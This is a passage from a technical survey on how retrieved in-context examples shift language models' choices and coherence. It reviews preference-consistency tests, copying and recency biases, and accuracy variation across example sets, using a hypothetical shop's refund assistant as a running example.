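A utility function that fits all the purchases to within a given e also fits any part of them, so pooled purchases cannot be more consistent than either batch alone. Some drop in measured consistency is likely whenever the choices are noisy, because a larger collection has more chances to contain a contradiction. To allow for this, a tester can pool two equally large batches that both used S and treat the result as a baseline, much like repeat-run agreement. Only a further drop when S′ replaces S in one batch suggests that the change of examples affected the choices.

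The test misses some flips. At $1 for tea and $2 for coffee, the assistant bought different gifts under S and S′, but both cost exactly $10, so a buyer who liked them equally could have chosen either. The pooled index for those two purchases alone would be 1, but the agreement rate catches the flip. Andrews points out that exact ties in cost can also leave the CCEI at 1 even when GARP fails. Drawing new prices at random for every purchase avoids both problems.

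A low pooled score can also reflect correct behavior. If S records gifts to a customer who drinks coffee and S′ records gifts to one who drinks tea, the assistant should buy different gifts for each. Andrews recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. By the same reasoning, the pooled test is valid only if all the example sets represent the same person or policy.

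Seror (2025) offers a precedent for pooling choices from different sources. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, he asked 39 models moral questions under budget-like constraints, then combined the answers of the seven most consistent models into 500 mixed datasets. In each dataset, he sorted the models into groups whose choices together satisfied GARP. Depending on the pair, two models landed in the same group in 24% to 48% of the datasets. Applying this method to example sets instead of models would show which sets lead to compatible choices.

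### How models score on budget tests

An early study of a language model's coherence, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The study repeated this set of 25 choices 100 times in each of four domains: risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. GPT-3.5's average CCEI was very high, between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people given the same tasks.

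Average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901 when the prompt stated prices as points per unit of a good rather than units per point, although the budgets were the same. With 11 listed options instead of a free choice, the averages were between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell in both formats, but by less.

The high scores were unlikely to be luck, since 99.9% of simulated buyers choosing at random violated GARP over the 25 budgets. A shorter test would be much weaker, because a random buyer would contradict itself only one time in nine on the two budgets in the gift example. A high score also doesn't mean the choices are sensible. An assistant that spent every budget entirely on tea would have a CCEI of 1.

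*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. The table gives the average CCEI for the risk task, then for the social task.

| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
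| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The format had little effect on the two large models' scores but lowered those of both small ones. In the first column, the model's earlier purchases stayed in the prompt, so the 25 decisions were not independent. A support system that answers each customer in a fresh prompt has no record of earlier choices to keep its new ones consistent.

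The prompts also contained one example, which split the points 90 to 10 and showed how to calculate the payoffs. Removing it made no significant difference on the risk task. On the social task, removing it slightly raised GPT-4o's score and lowered those of DeepSeek and Qwen. Comparing one fixed example with none is very different from comparing two retrieved sets of examples.

Results on personas show why the pooled step matters. Telling the models to act as, say, a mathematician or an elderly person did not significantly change any model's CCEI. In a second group of tasks, such as sharing $100 with another player, personas significantly changed the decisions in 35.7% of comparisons. Although the results come from different tasks, they fit the gift example, where the assistant's preference changes between sets while its score within each set stays at 1.

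### What two goods cannot show

With only two goods, any incoherent set of purchases contains a pair that clash directly. A longer cycle with no such pair needs at least three goods. For example, suppose the assistant has $2 and buys one packet each time:

| Price of tea, coffee, cocoa | Buys | Could have bought for $1 | Could not afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $1, $3 | tea | coffee | cocoa |
| $3, $2, $1 | coffee | cocoa | tea |
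| $1, $3, $2 | cocoa | tea | coffee |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they imply a preference for tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. The CCEI is 0.5. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues could have observed such a cycle, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence about choices among many products. Testing more goods is easy with a language model, which can answer far more questions than a human volunteer.

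### Reading preferences from option scores

Budget tests only use the final choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also looked at how strongly a model leans towards each option. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score u, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For options A and B at temperature τ,

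$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}$$

Economists use the same formula in a standard model of choice, with utilities in place of the scores. They normally have to infer the utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from seven open models. For five proprietary models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers or used the ones the provider reported.

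Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and risk, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers calculated six indices, each with a maximum of 1.

| Index | What a score of 1 means | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the model always answers with a listed option | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | two identical options get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
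| Monotonicity | higher return with lower risk always wins | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | three pairwise choices never form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | gradually improving an option passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its results table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. With either figure, the models mostly rank investments coherently, though the strength of their preferences depends on which other options are offered. The last index is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between two options when a useless third option is added. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15.

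The low reflexivity scores come from position bias, which the researchers corrected for by averaging over both option orders before calculating the transitivity index. A live system that always lists the options in one order lacks this correction, so its choices may be less coherent than the transitivity index suggests.

The same formula could measure the effect of examples, with D as the change in the log odds when S′ replaces S. It would show how far the examples had moved a preference even if the choice stayed the same. Buchanan and Foster did not vary worked examples.

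### Coherent alone, incoherent together

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and found the pattern that the pooled test is meant to detect, but between two kinds of question instead of two example sets. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a written description of a person's tastes. One kind of question asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. The other showed two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make them equally attractive.

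Suppose two hotel rooms both cost $200. When asked about each room separately, a model estimates that a particular person would pay up to $220 for the first and $260 for the second, which makes the second the better deal by $40. When asked to compare the rooms directly, its answer is that the second would have to be $10 cheaper to match the first. The separate valuations cannot contradict each other, because a utility function can adopt both, so the conflict appears only when the tester combines them with the direct comparison.

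All six models failed an overall test of whether one utility function could fit both kinds of answer. The researchers averaged 15 answers to each question and allowed for the remaining randomness, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different values in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. The preferred offer clearly reversed far less often, in six of the 48 comparisons for Opus 4.8 and in one for GPT-5.5. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever the person has already spent, so a failure could partly reflect that assumption.

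### Tests across retrieved examples

No published study appears to have applied GARP, the CCEI or a transitivity test to choices pooled across retrieved example sets. The closest study is Kim, Kovach and colleagues' *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), whose 2026 revision covers GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. They put up to 125 of a simulated customer's past investments in the prompt and asked for recommendations at 25 new sets of prices. They compared the recommendations with what the customer would have chosen, but did not test whether recommendations based on different histories were consistent with each other. Their confidence intervals also hold the history fixed, so they leave out the variation from showing a different five choices by the same customer.

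One of their observations suggests how pooled choices could contradict each other. With a single past choice in the prompt, GPT copied its pattern, often putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive of two assets that were equally likely to pay out. Suppose one such history led GPT to spend all $10 on asset B when A cost $1 and B cost $2, and another led it to spend all $10 on A when the prices were swapped. In each case, the bundle it chose in the other case would have cost only $5, so the pooled CCEI would be 0.5.

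## Why do retrieved examples change a model's choice?

A model may copy the pattern of a retrieved example, as GPT often did when a prompt contained only one of a customer's past investments. It may also lean towards the answer given in most of the examples, or the answer nearest the end of the prompt. Or it may use the examples as evidence of which rule applies, which is what the builders of these systems want. Retrieval affects all of these because the retriever picks examples for their similarity to the query and usually sets their order.

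### Copying the answer of a near-identical example

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found a "copying effect", in which a model's answer leans heavily towards the label of an example that closely resembles the query. In the paper's illustration, the query is a review complaining that a player is not worth its price, and one of three examples makes nearly the same complaint. The model answers "great" when that example is labelled "great" and "terrible" when it is labelled "terrible". But changing that one label also changes the majority label among the three examples, so this case alone cannot show that the model copied.

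A better test included an exact copy of the query among the examples, with either the right label or the wrong one. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the copy's label 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

With random examples, GPT-J gave the wrong label to about 16% of the reviews in this dataset. A single mislabelled copy raised that to 74%. The study normally used 16 examples per prompt, so one label could rarely change the majority.

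These figures come from the channel method, which infers the model's answer by comparing how probable the query's text is after each label. A support assistant instead generates a decision after reading the complaint. The channel method may exaggerate copying, because a text that has already followed a label in the prompt is likely to look probable after that label again.

The effect probably doesn't depend on the channel method, though, because a remedy for copying also helped when GPT-J produced its labels directly. To avoid needing labelled data, Lyu and colleagues retrieved sentences similar to the query and gave them random labels. To reduce copying, they replaced each retrieved sentence with its neighbour in the source text, which was less similar to the query. They also used synonyms in the examples, such as "good" where the answer options were "great" and "terrible", so that the model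 could not just repeat a label. These changes raised GPT-J's average score from 53.9% to 64.8% on three of the nine datasets. On the other six, the gain was under two points.

A model doesn't always copy an example's label, even when the example exactly matches the test input. When the matching example had the wrong label, GPT-J still gave the right answer about a quarter of the time, and GPT-NeoX did so a little under a fifth of the time.

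It is often sensible for a model to follow a closely matching example. If the online shop refunded one customer for a cracked jug, the next customer with a cracked jug has a fair claim to a refund. Copying the earlier decision is wrong when that decision was a mistake, or when the two complaints share their wording but differ in something that matters, such as who caused the damage.

### The pull of the most common and the latest answer

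Language models also tend to favour the answer that appears most often among the examples (majority bias) and answers that appear late in the prompt (recency bias). *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) offers an explanation for both biases and for copying.

Their explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in its prompt. A model contains many attention heads, each of which does this in its own way. For each earlier position p, a head computes a score s_p for how well that position matches the current one, here the end of the prompt. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the information v_p stored at each position:

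$$o=\sum_p \alpha_p v_p,\qquad \alpha_p=\frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}}$$

Yu and Ananiadou gave GPT-J and Llama-7B four labelled sentences and a fifth to classify. The labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn what they stood for only from the examples. In each model, six attention heads mainly promoted "foo" and six mainly promoted "bar". Disabling the six that promoted the correct answer reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

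The researchers hypothesize that these heads compare the new sentence with each example and pass on that example's label in proportion to the match. When the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, the predictions changed mainly because the attention weights did. Removing one of the two "foo" examples lowered the total weight on "foo" and raised the weight on "bar". Majority bias follows from the formula, because every additional example with a given answer adds to that answer's share of the weight. Recency bias arises partly because the model also encodes each word's position, which raises the scores of later positions.

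A made-up example for the shop shows how these effects compete. Suppose the prompt contains one refund case and two credit cases, and a single attention head gives them the scores in the table. A case's score increases by 0.5 if it comes last.

| Prompt | Score of refund case | Scores of credit cases | Weight on refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position has no effect | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Refund case comes last | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.58 |
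| A credit case comes last | 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Refund case nearly identical to the complaint | 3.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the refund case is the best match, but the two credit cases together outweigh it. Putting the refund case last reverses the result, even though the cases are the same. In the last row, one case matches so closely that it outweighs the other two, which is how the copying effect appears in this account. A real model has many heads and layers, so its choice may not follow the weights of any one head.

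The attention account is also incomplete. Yu and Ananiadou tried to correct the biases inside the heads they had identified by removing the influence of position and boosting the answer that had fewer examples. On average, this reduced recency bias by 17% and majority bias by 22%, so most of both biases remained. Some of the recency effect seems to arise in layers before these heads.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found a related effect in larger models, up to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They changed the labelling rule within the prompt. One version began with normal labels and then switched to flipped ones, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative". Another began with flipped labels, and a third alternated between the two. If order did not matter, a model's predictions would be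 the same in all three versions once the prompt had included equal numbers of normal and flipped examples. The predictions differed in almost every combination of task and model, and they favoured whichever rule had appeared last.

Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour examples near the end of its prompt. In a retrieved prompt, the last example is usually the one most similar to the query, which may also be the oldest. To benefit from recency bias after changing its policy, a shop would have to sort the retrieved cases by date, with the newest last.

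Placing the most similar example last also makes it hard to tell whether a model copies that example's label because of its similarity or its position. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) defines a copy rate, the share of predictions that match the last example's label, and compares prompts with true, shuffled and arbitrary new labels. If shuffling makes little difference and the copy rate is high, the model is responding to format or position instead of combining the examples' content. But when the last example is also the closest match, a high copy rate could equally be due to similarity. Moving the closest match to the front of the prompt would separate the two explanations.

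### Examples as evidence of the task

Examples can also change a model's choice by indicating which task, rule or persona applies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change of belief, meaning a probability inferred from the model's answers.

Let c be a persona, for instance a narcissist, and c′ its absence. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the persona after the model has read the examples x:

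$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The first term, b, is the log odds before any examples, and it is negative if the behaviour is unlikely by default. The second term measures the evidence in the examples. If each of N examples supported the persona equally and independently, the evidence would be γN, where γ sets the strength of one example. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns, however, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply by a discount N^(−α). With P for the probability of an answer that fits the persona,

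$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The full model also has a term for activation steering, which directly changes the numbers inside the network. This term is zero when a system changes only its examples.

With the invented values b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N:

| Supporting examples N | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
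| 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.95 |

The behaviour becomes the more probable option when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossing point:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}=3^2=9$$

The model's choice flips most easily when the probability of the behaviour is near 0.5. Going from eight supporting examples to ten raises the probability from 0.46 to 0.54, which changes the preferred answer. Going from 34 to 36 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.95. A larger change in probability can also leave the choice unchanged. The first example raises the probability by 0.07, more than the 0.04 added by the tenth, but the behaviour remains unlikely.

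If the model samples its answers, two runs of the same prompt agree only half the time at the crossing point, so answers to these queries also vary the most by chance. This matches the earlier finding that Jev's verdicts changed only on items with an average probability close to 0.5.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model with statements that a person with a certain outlook would or would not endorse. The five outlooks included psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 statements with that person's answers, and the language model then had to answer "Yes" or "No" to a new statement. In each dataset, the person would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. Always repeating the most common answer would therefore match the person's answer only about half the time, so majority bias cannot explain the results.

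The probabilities followed the predicted S-shaped curve. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.98, and its predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The tests also included two models of similar size, from the Qwen and Gemma families.

The close fit is limited evidence about retrieval. The held-out results came from different steering strengths rather than new kinds of examples. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected the models to approach 100% within 128 examples. They also fitted the formula to average behaviour at each N, which removes the variation between different sets of the same size. If a shop's assistant always receives three cases, N is fixed and this is the only variation that matters.

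Two of Kossen and colleagues' results fit the formula badly. Changing the order of the examples changed their models' predictions, but the formula does not account for order. The formula also implies that enough consistent examples will make any behaviour nearly certain. When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels of familiar tasks, however, the models' predictions remained less certain than with normal labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. Telling the models about the flip helped only when there were few examples. Bigelow and colleagues, using the newer Llama-3.1-8B, got a similar S-shaped curve on a sentiment task with rearranged labels, so the limit may not hold for every model or task.

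### What retrieval adds

Bigelow and colleagues studied prompts in which every example supports the same behaviour, but their assumptions also allow for mixed sets. If n₊ of the N examples support an option and n₋ oppose it, the log odds become

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b+\gamma\,\frac{n_+-n_-}{N^{\alpha}}$$

If the shop's assistant has no initial preference between refund and credit, b = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as before, the three refunds in the first prompt give log odds of 3/√3 = 1.73 and a refund probability of 0.85. The one refund and two credits in the second prompt give log odds of −0.58 and a refund probability of 0.36.

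If the shop drew its three examples at random, the same update would hardly matter. In a pool of 100 old cases, 70 of them refunds, the two new cases would lower the share of refunds from 70% to 68.6%, and a random set of three would include at least one of them only about 6% of the time. The retriever includes both whenever the same complaint comes in, because they are among the closest matches. A small change to the pool can therefore replace most of the examples in the prompt for certain customers.

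Similar examples also tend to have the same answer, so they often favour the same choice. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* by controlling which classes the examples came from. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including two versions of GPT-3.5, five examples per query on nine classification tasks. Retrieving similar examples helped the models tell the classes apart. When the similar examples came only from the wrong classes, the models did worse than with random examples. The models evidently followed the labels of similar cases even when those labels were wrong for the query. This extends the copying result beyond GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, although all four models are now old.

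But when every example came from the correct class, the models were also less likely to answer with one of the permitted labels in the expected form. Similarly, a prompt with only refund examples would not show the shop's assistant that credit is an option unless the instruction included it.

Similar cases share an answer more often on some tasks than on others. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Gao, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) retrieved four examples per query and counted how many had the same correct label as the query. About 43% did on a task with four labels, 30% on one with five and 22% on one with 28. These rates are above the 25%, 20% and 4% expected by chance if labels were equally common, but most of the retrieved examples still had a different label from the query. Fine distinctions, such as "negative" against "very negative", depend on details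 that a general similarity score can miss.

In one of the researchers' cases, the model's choice changed on a query where it was already undecided. Google's Flan-PaLM 2 had to name the emotion in the message "Ok! I like making friends", and without examples, "love" and "joy" were its two most likely labels. The four most similar examples were all about friends, but only one had either of those labels, and the model chose "joy". When the researchers retrieved only examples labelled "love" or "joy", it chose "love", the correct label.

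Similar cases are also often less informative than their number suggests. Suppose a shipment of blenders arrives with cracked jugs and one employee grants credit for all of them. Eight retrieved complaints from that shipment really reflect one person's decision on one day. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent cases, which for k cases with a correlation of ρ between their outcomes is

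$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With k = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the eight complaints provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, but the belief formula counts them as eight independent ones. Language models may overcount in a similar way, since in the attention account each additional case adds to its answer's share of the weight, even if it repeats another. If so, some of the flips that follow a batch of near-duplicates are unwarranted, even when every decision in the batch was reasonable.

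### The dispute over random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that giving the examples random answers did very little damage to performance, which suggests that models learn little from those answers. The study tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and used two methods to read answers from each. It covered 26 datasets, though the largest models ran on only six of them. Each prompt contained 16 examples drawn at random from the training data.

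Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by at most about five points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even labels that were always wrong could preserve most of the benefit of having examples. GPT-J kept 97% of that benefit on multiple choice, though its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models generated their answers directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model the kind of text it will receive, the possible answers and the format to use.

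The result changes when the examples are similar to the query. Lyu and colleagues repeated the earlier study's comparison with GPT-J on three sets of reviews. Correct and random labels again gave fairly similar results when the examples were drawn at random, but random labels did significantly worse than correct ones when the examples were the nearest ones in the training data.

The copying effect explains how both findings can be true. A random example is usually a poor match for the query, so no single label has much influence, and the set still shows the possible answers and the format. The label of a close match has far more influence. In the extreme case, where the example was identical to the query, GPT-J was right 90.8% of the time when the copy had the correct label and 26.1% of the time when it had the wrong one. If a coin toss chose between the two labels, GPT-J would be right about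 58% of the time, more than 30 points below its accuracy with the correct label.

Long and colleagues reach a compatible explanation by separating the effects of the examples. Incorrect labels left the models just as good at giving a permitted answer in the expected form, but made them worse at choosing the correct one. With random examples, most of the improvement came from the form of the answers, so incorrect labels reduced overall performance only modestly. Retrieval mainly improves the choice of answer, which is what incorrect labels make worse.

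Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that labels barely matter even for random examples. Across nine tasks, random labels almost always reduced the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, provided the model could do the task. Accuracy often fell less, because a probability can drop a long way before the answer changes. They also point out that Min and colleagues used at most 16 examples and that only one of the earlier models had over 20 billion parameters. Random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, and they affected larger models more strongly. Some of the earlier models may also have been close to guessing on certain tasks, so random labels could not have made them much worse.

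Their most direct evidence that models learn from labels comes from a task that no model could have seen in training. They took 109 private messages between two of the researchers and asked the models who had written each one. The models could learn who wrote in which style only from the labels. Llama 2 did better than chance at all three sizes, and its accuracy rose with the number of examples.

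Min and colleagues compared overall scores, so their finding does not show that random labels left individual choices unchanged. In the shop's case, a wrongly recorded decision may do little harm as one of 16 random examples, but it could determine the outcome for any customer whose complaint closely matches it.

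## How much do answers change on tasks with a correct answer?

With a small or old language model, replacing one ordinary example set with another can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-2 with 30 random sets of four examples on each of four classification tasks. On every task, the best and worst sets were more than 30 points apart. On three of the four, GPT-2 did worse than random guessing with the worst set. For example, its worst accuracy at sorting questions into six types was 10.0%, when guessing would have scored 16.7%.

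Part of this spread came from the order of the examples, so the researchers tried all 24 orders of each set and kept the best. This raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average, but accuracy at sorting news stories by topic still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%, depending on the set.

Like most results in this section, these figures are accuracies. Few studies compare the answers query by query, as the ICL Consistency Test does. The earlier formula for disagreement covered questions with two options. With any number of options, the error rates e₁ and e₂ of two example sets still limit the share d of queries with different answers:

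$$|e_1-e_2| \le d \le e_1+e_2$$

The lower limit holds because if one set leads to the right answer on a query and the other to a wrong one, the two answers must differ. The upper limit holds because two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong. The best and worst sets must have led to different answers on at least 46.9% of the news stories, and possibly on as many as 87.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two GPT-3 models, Ada and the larger Babbage, with five random sets each. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across sets, in percentage points.

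| Model | News topics (4 labels) | Product reviews (2 labels) | Film reviews (2 labels) | Question types (6 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.5 ± 9.3 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 61.7 ± 14.4 | 29.4 ± 12.8 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 62.9 ± 17.5 | 87.0 ± 6.1 | 65.0 ± 10.2 | 21.2 ± 6.6 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 68.0 ± 14.0 | 93.4 ± 0.8 | 92.2 ± 2.7 | 27.4 ± 5.8 |

Babbage was fairly stable on both kinds of review but not on news topics. If accuracies follow a bell curve, those from two random sets of examples differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. For Babbage on news topics that is 16 points, so swapping one set for another would typically change at least 16% of its answers. But five sets give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

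### Comparing retrievers

Retrieval replaces the random draw, but accuracy still varies between retrievers. In *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B eight examples per query, chosen at random, by BM25 or by embedding similarity. The last column of the table applies the limits above to the two retrievers.

| Task | Random | BM25 | Embeddings | Answers that could differ between the retrievers |
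|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST-2) | 94.4% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 0.7% to 10.3% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 70.9% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 3.6% to 42.8% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% to 15.1% |
| Language inference, three labels (MNLI) | 51.0% | 57.0% | 57.8% | 0.8% to 85.2% |
| Language inference, two labels (QNLI) | 56.2% | 59.0% | 61.3% | 2.3% to 79.7% |

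Both retrievers gave higher accuracy than random selection on every task in the table, by up to 9.5 points. The two retrievers' accuracies were much closer to each other, but the model may still have answered many examples differently depending on which one was used. On MNLI, where it was wrong over 40% of the time, the accuracies are consistent with nearly any amount of disagreement between the two sets of answers.

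Peng and colleagues compared four sentence encoders as retrievers, with one example per query, and found that the best encoder depended on the dataset. The best examples also depended on the model. On film reviews, one random draw of examples worked better than another with Llama-2-7B but worse with Llama-2-13B. An operator who tunes a retriever for one model therefore cannot assume that the same examples will suit a replacement model.

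### Number, order and choice of examples

Studies often recommend four or eight examples because average accuracy levels off at about that point. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) checked whether this holds for individual prompts. They tested eight models of up to 13 billion parameters on eight datasets. For each model and dataset, they drew five random sets of 20 examples and put each set in 20 random orders, which gave 100 sequences. They measured accuracy after adding each example in a sequence.

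Average accuracy leveled off after about eight examples, but accuracy in individual sequences kept jumping up and down until the twentieth and could peak at any point. The average curve is smooth because jumps in different sequences cancel out, but a live system runs only one sequence at a time. A jump in accuracy means that at least that share of answers changed, so a ninth or fifteenth example could still change some answers.

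With nearly every model and dataset, adding one example to a prompt that had none could make the model much more accurate or much less so, depending on the example.

Schoch and Ji then tried to pick examples that work well in any order. Using Llama-2-13B on QNLI, they scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts containing it, then built one set from the six highest scorers and another from the six lowest. Both sets gave steadier accuracy than random examples, but random examples gave higher accuracy whenever the prompt contained more than one example. Accuracy with the low-scoring set stayed at the level of a prompt without examples. Those examples may have had little effect on the model's answers, in which case the stability has little value.

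Newer small models also differ widely in how much the example set affects them. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Besides MNLI and QNLI, they used SciTail, which is based on science exam questions. They ran each setup with ten random example sets.

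The study reports 95% confidence intervals for the mean accuracy over the ten sets. Accuracy on a single set varies more than this mean does. For four of the models, the table shows the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across sets, calculated by multiplying half the width of each interval by 1.4.

| Model | QNLI | MNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 ± 2.7 | 50.4 ± 4.3 | 61.4 ± 5.7 |
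| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 82.0 ± 1.0 | 80.7 ± 0.7 | 74.6 ± 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.6 ± 0.2 | 80.9 ± 0.7 | 86.4 ± 1.4 |

These spreads are far smaller than GPT-2's, but each was measured with whichever number of examples, from one to 15, gave the model its best score. Other numbers of examples could give much worse results. Phi-4-mini matched Gemma 2 on MNLI with 15 examples, but its score collapsed with five or fewer, and with one example it gave every query the same answer.

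Even for Gemma 2 on QNLI, two example sets that each gave 89.6% accuracy could disagree on up to 20.8% of the queries.

### Correct examples that hurt

Even correct examples can make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with 32 labelled film-review examples and replaced some or all of them with edited versions. For instance, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to begin with "I can't say", and changed its label from positive to negative, so the edited example was as correct as the original.

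When edited examples replaced all 32 originals, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. These drops mean that at least 39.5% of Llama-2-7B's answers changed, and at least 32.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The changes are unwarranted, because a review's sentiment doesn't depend on whether other reviews contain negations.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited examples change what the model expects its input to look like. After many sentences in which "can't" reverses the meaning, the model may apply the same reversal to plain sentences. The models had not simply lost track of the task, since every example came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, and replacing the original examples with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, hurt performance much less than the edits did.

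They express the difference between a correct example and a useful one with a formula. If R(D) is the expected error rate with example set D, the utility of example i is

$$\Delta R(D,i)=R(D\setminus i)-R(D)$$

An example's utility is the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a negative value means that the example raises the error rate. Labels can be checked for correctness one example at a time, but utility also depends on the other examples in the prompt and on the queries. A shop could therefore verify every decision in its pool and still retrieve a set that makes its assistant less accurate.

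A retriever that relies on similarity may not filter out such examples. The edited reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.919 to the originals, although their sentiment had changed. But Qiu and colleagues built their example sets by editing, so their results do not show how often a real retriever would return a set full of negations.

The position of the edited examples affected models differently. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited examples came last and 72.9% when their positions were random, which is consistent with recency bias. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, at 85.2%, when the edited examples came first.

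Larger and newer models were much less affected. On film reviews, the accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. The researchers also tested models on logic problems, with eight worked examples per prompt. They added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises, without changing the reasoning or answers. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems.

| Model | No examples | Original examples | All examples edited |
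|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the edited examples than with none. Qwen3.5-27B lost only 0.5 points and Gemma-4-31B 1.3. Gemma was slightly more accurate without any examples, so it may have changed little partly because it had little need for them. Given these accuracies, up to 29.5% of Gemma's answers could still differ between the original and edited sets.

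### Label bias across example sets

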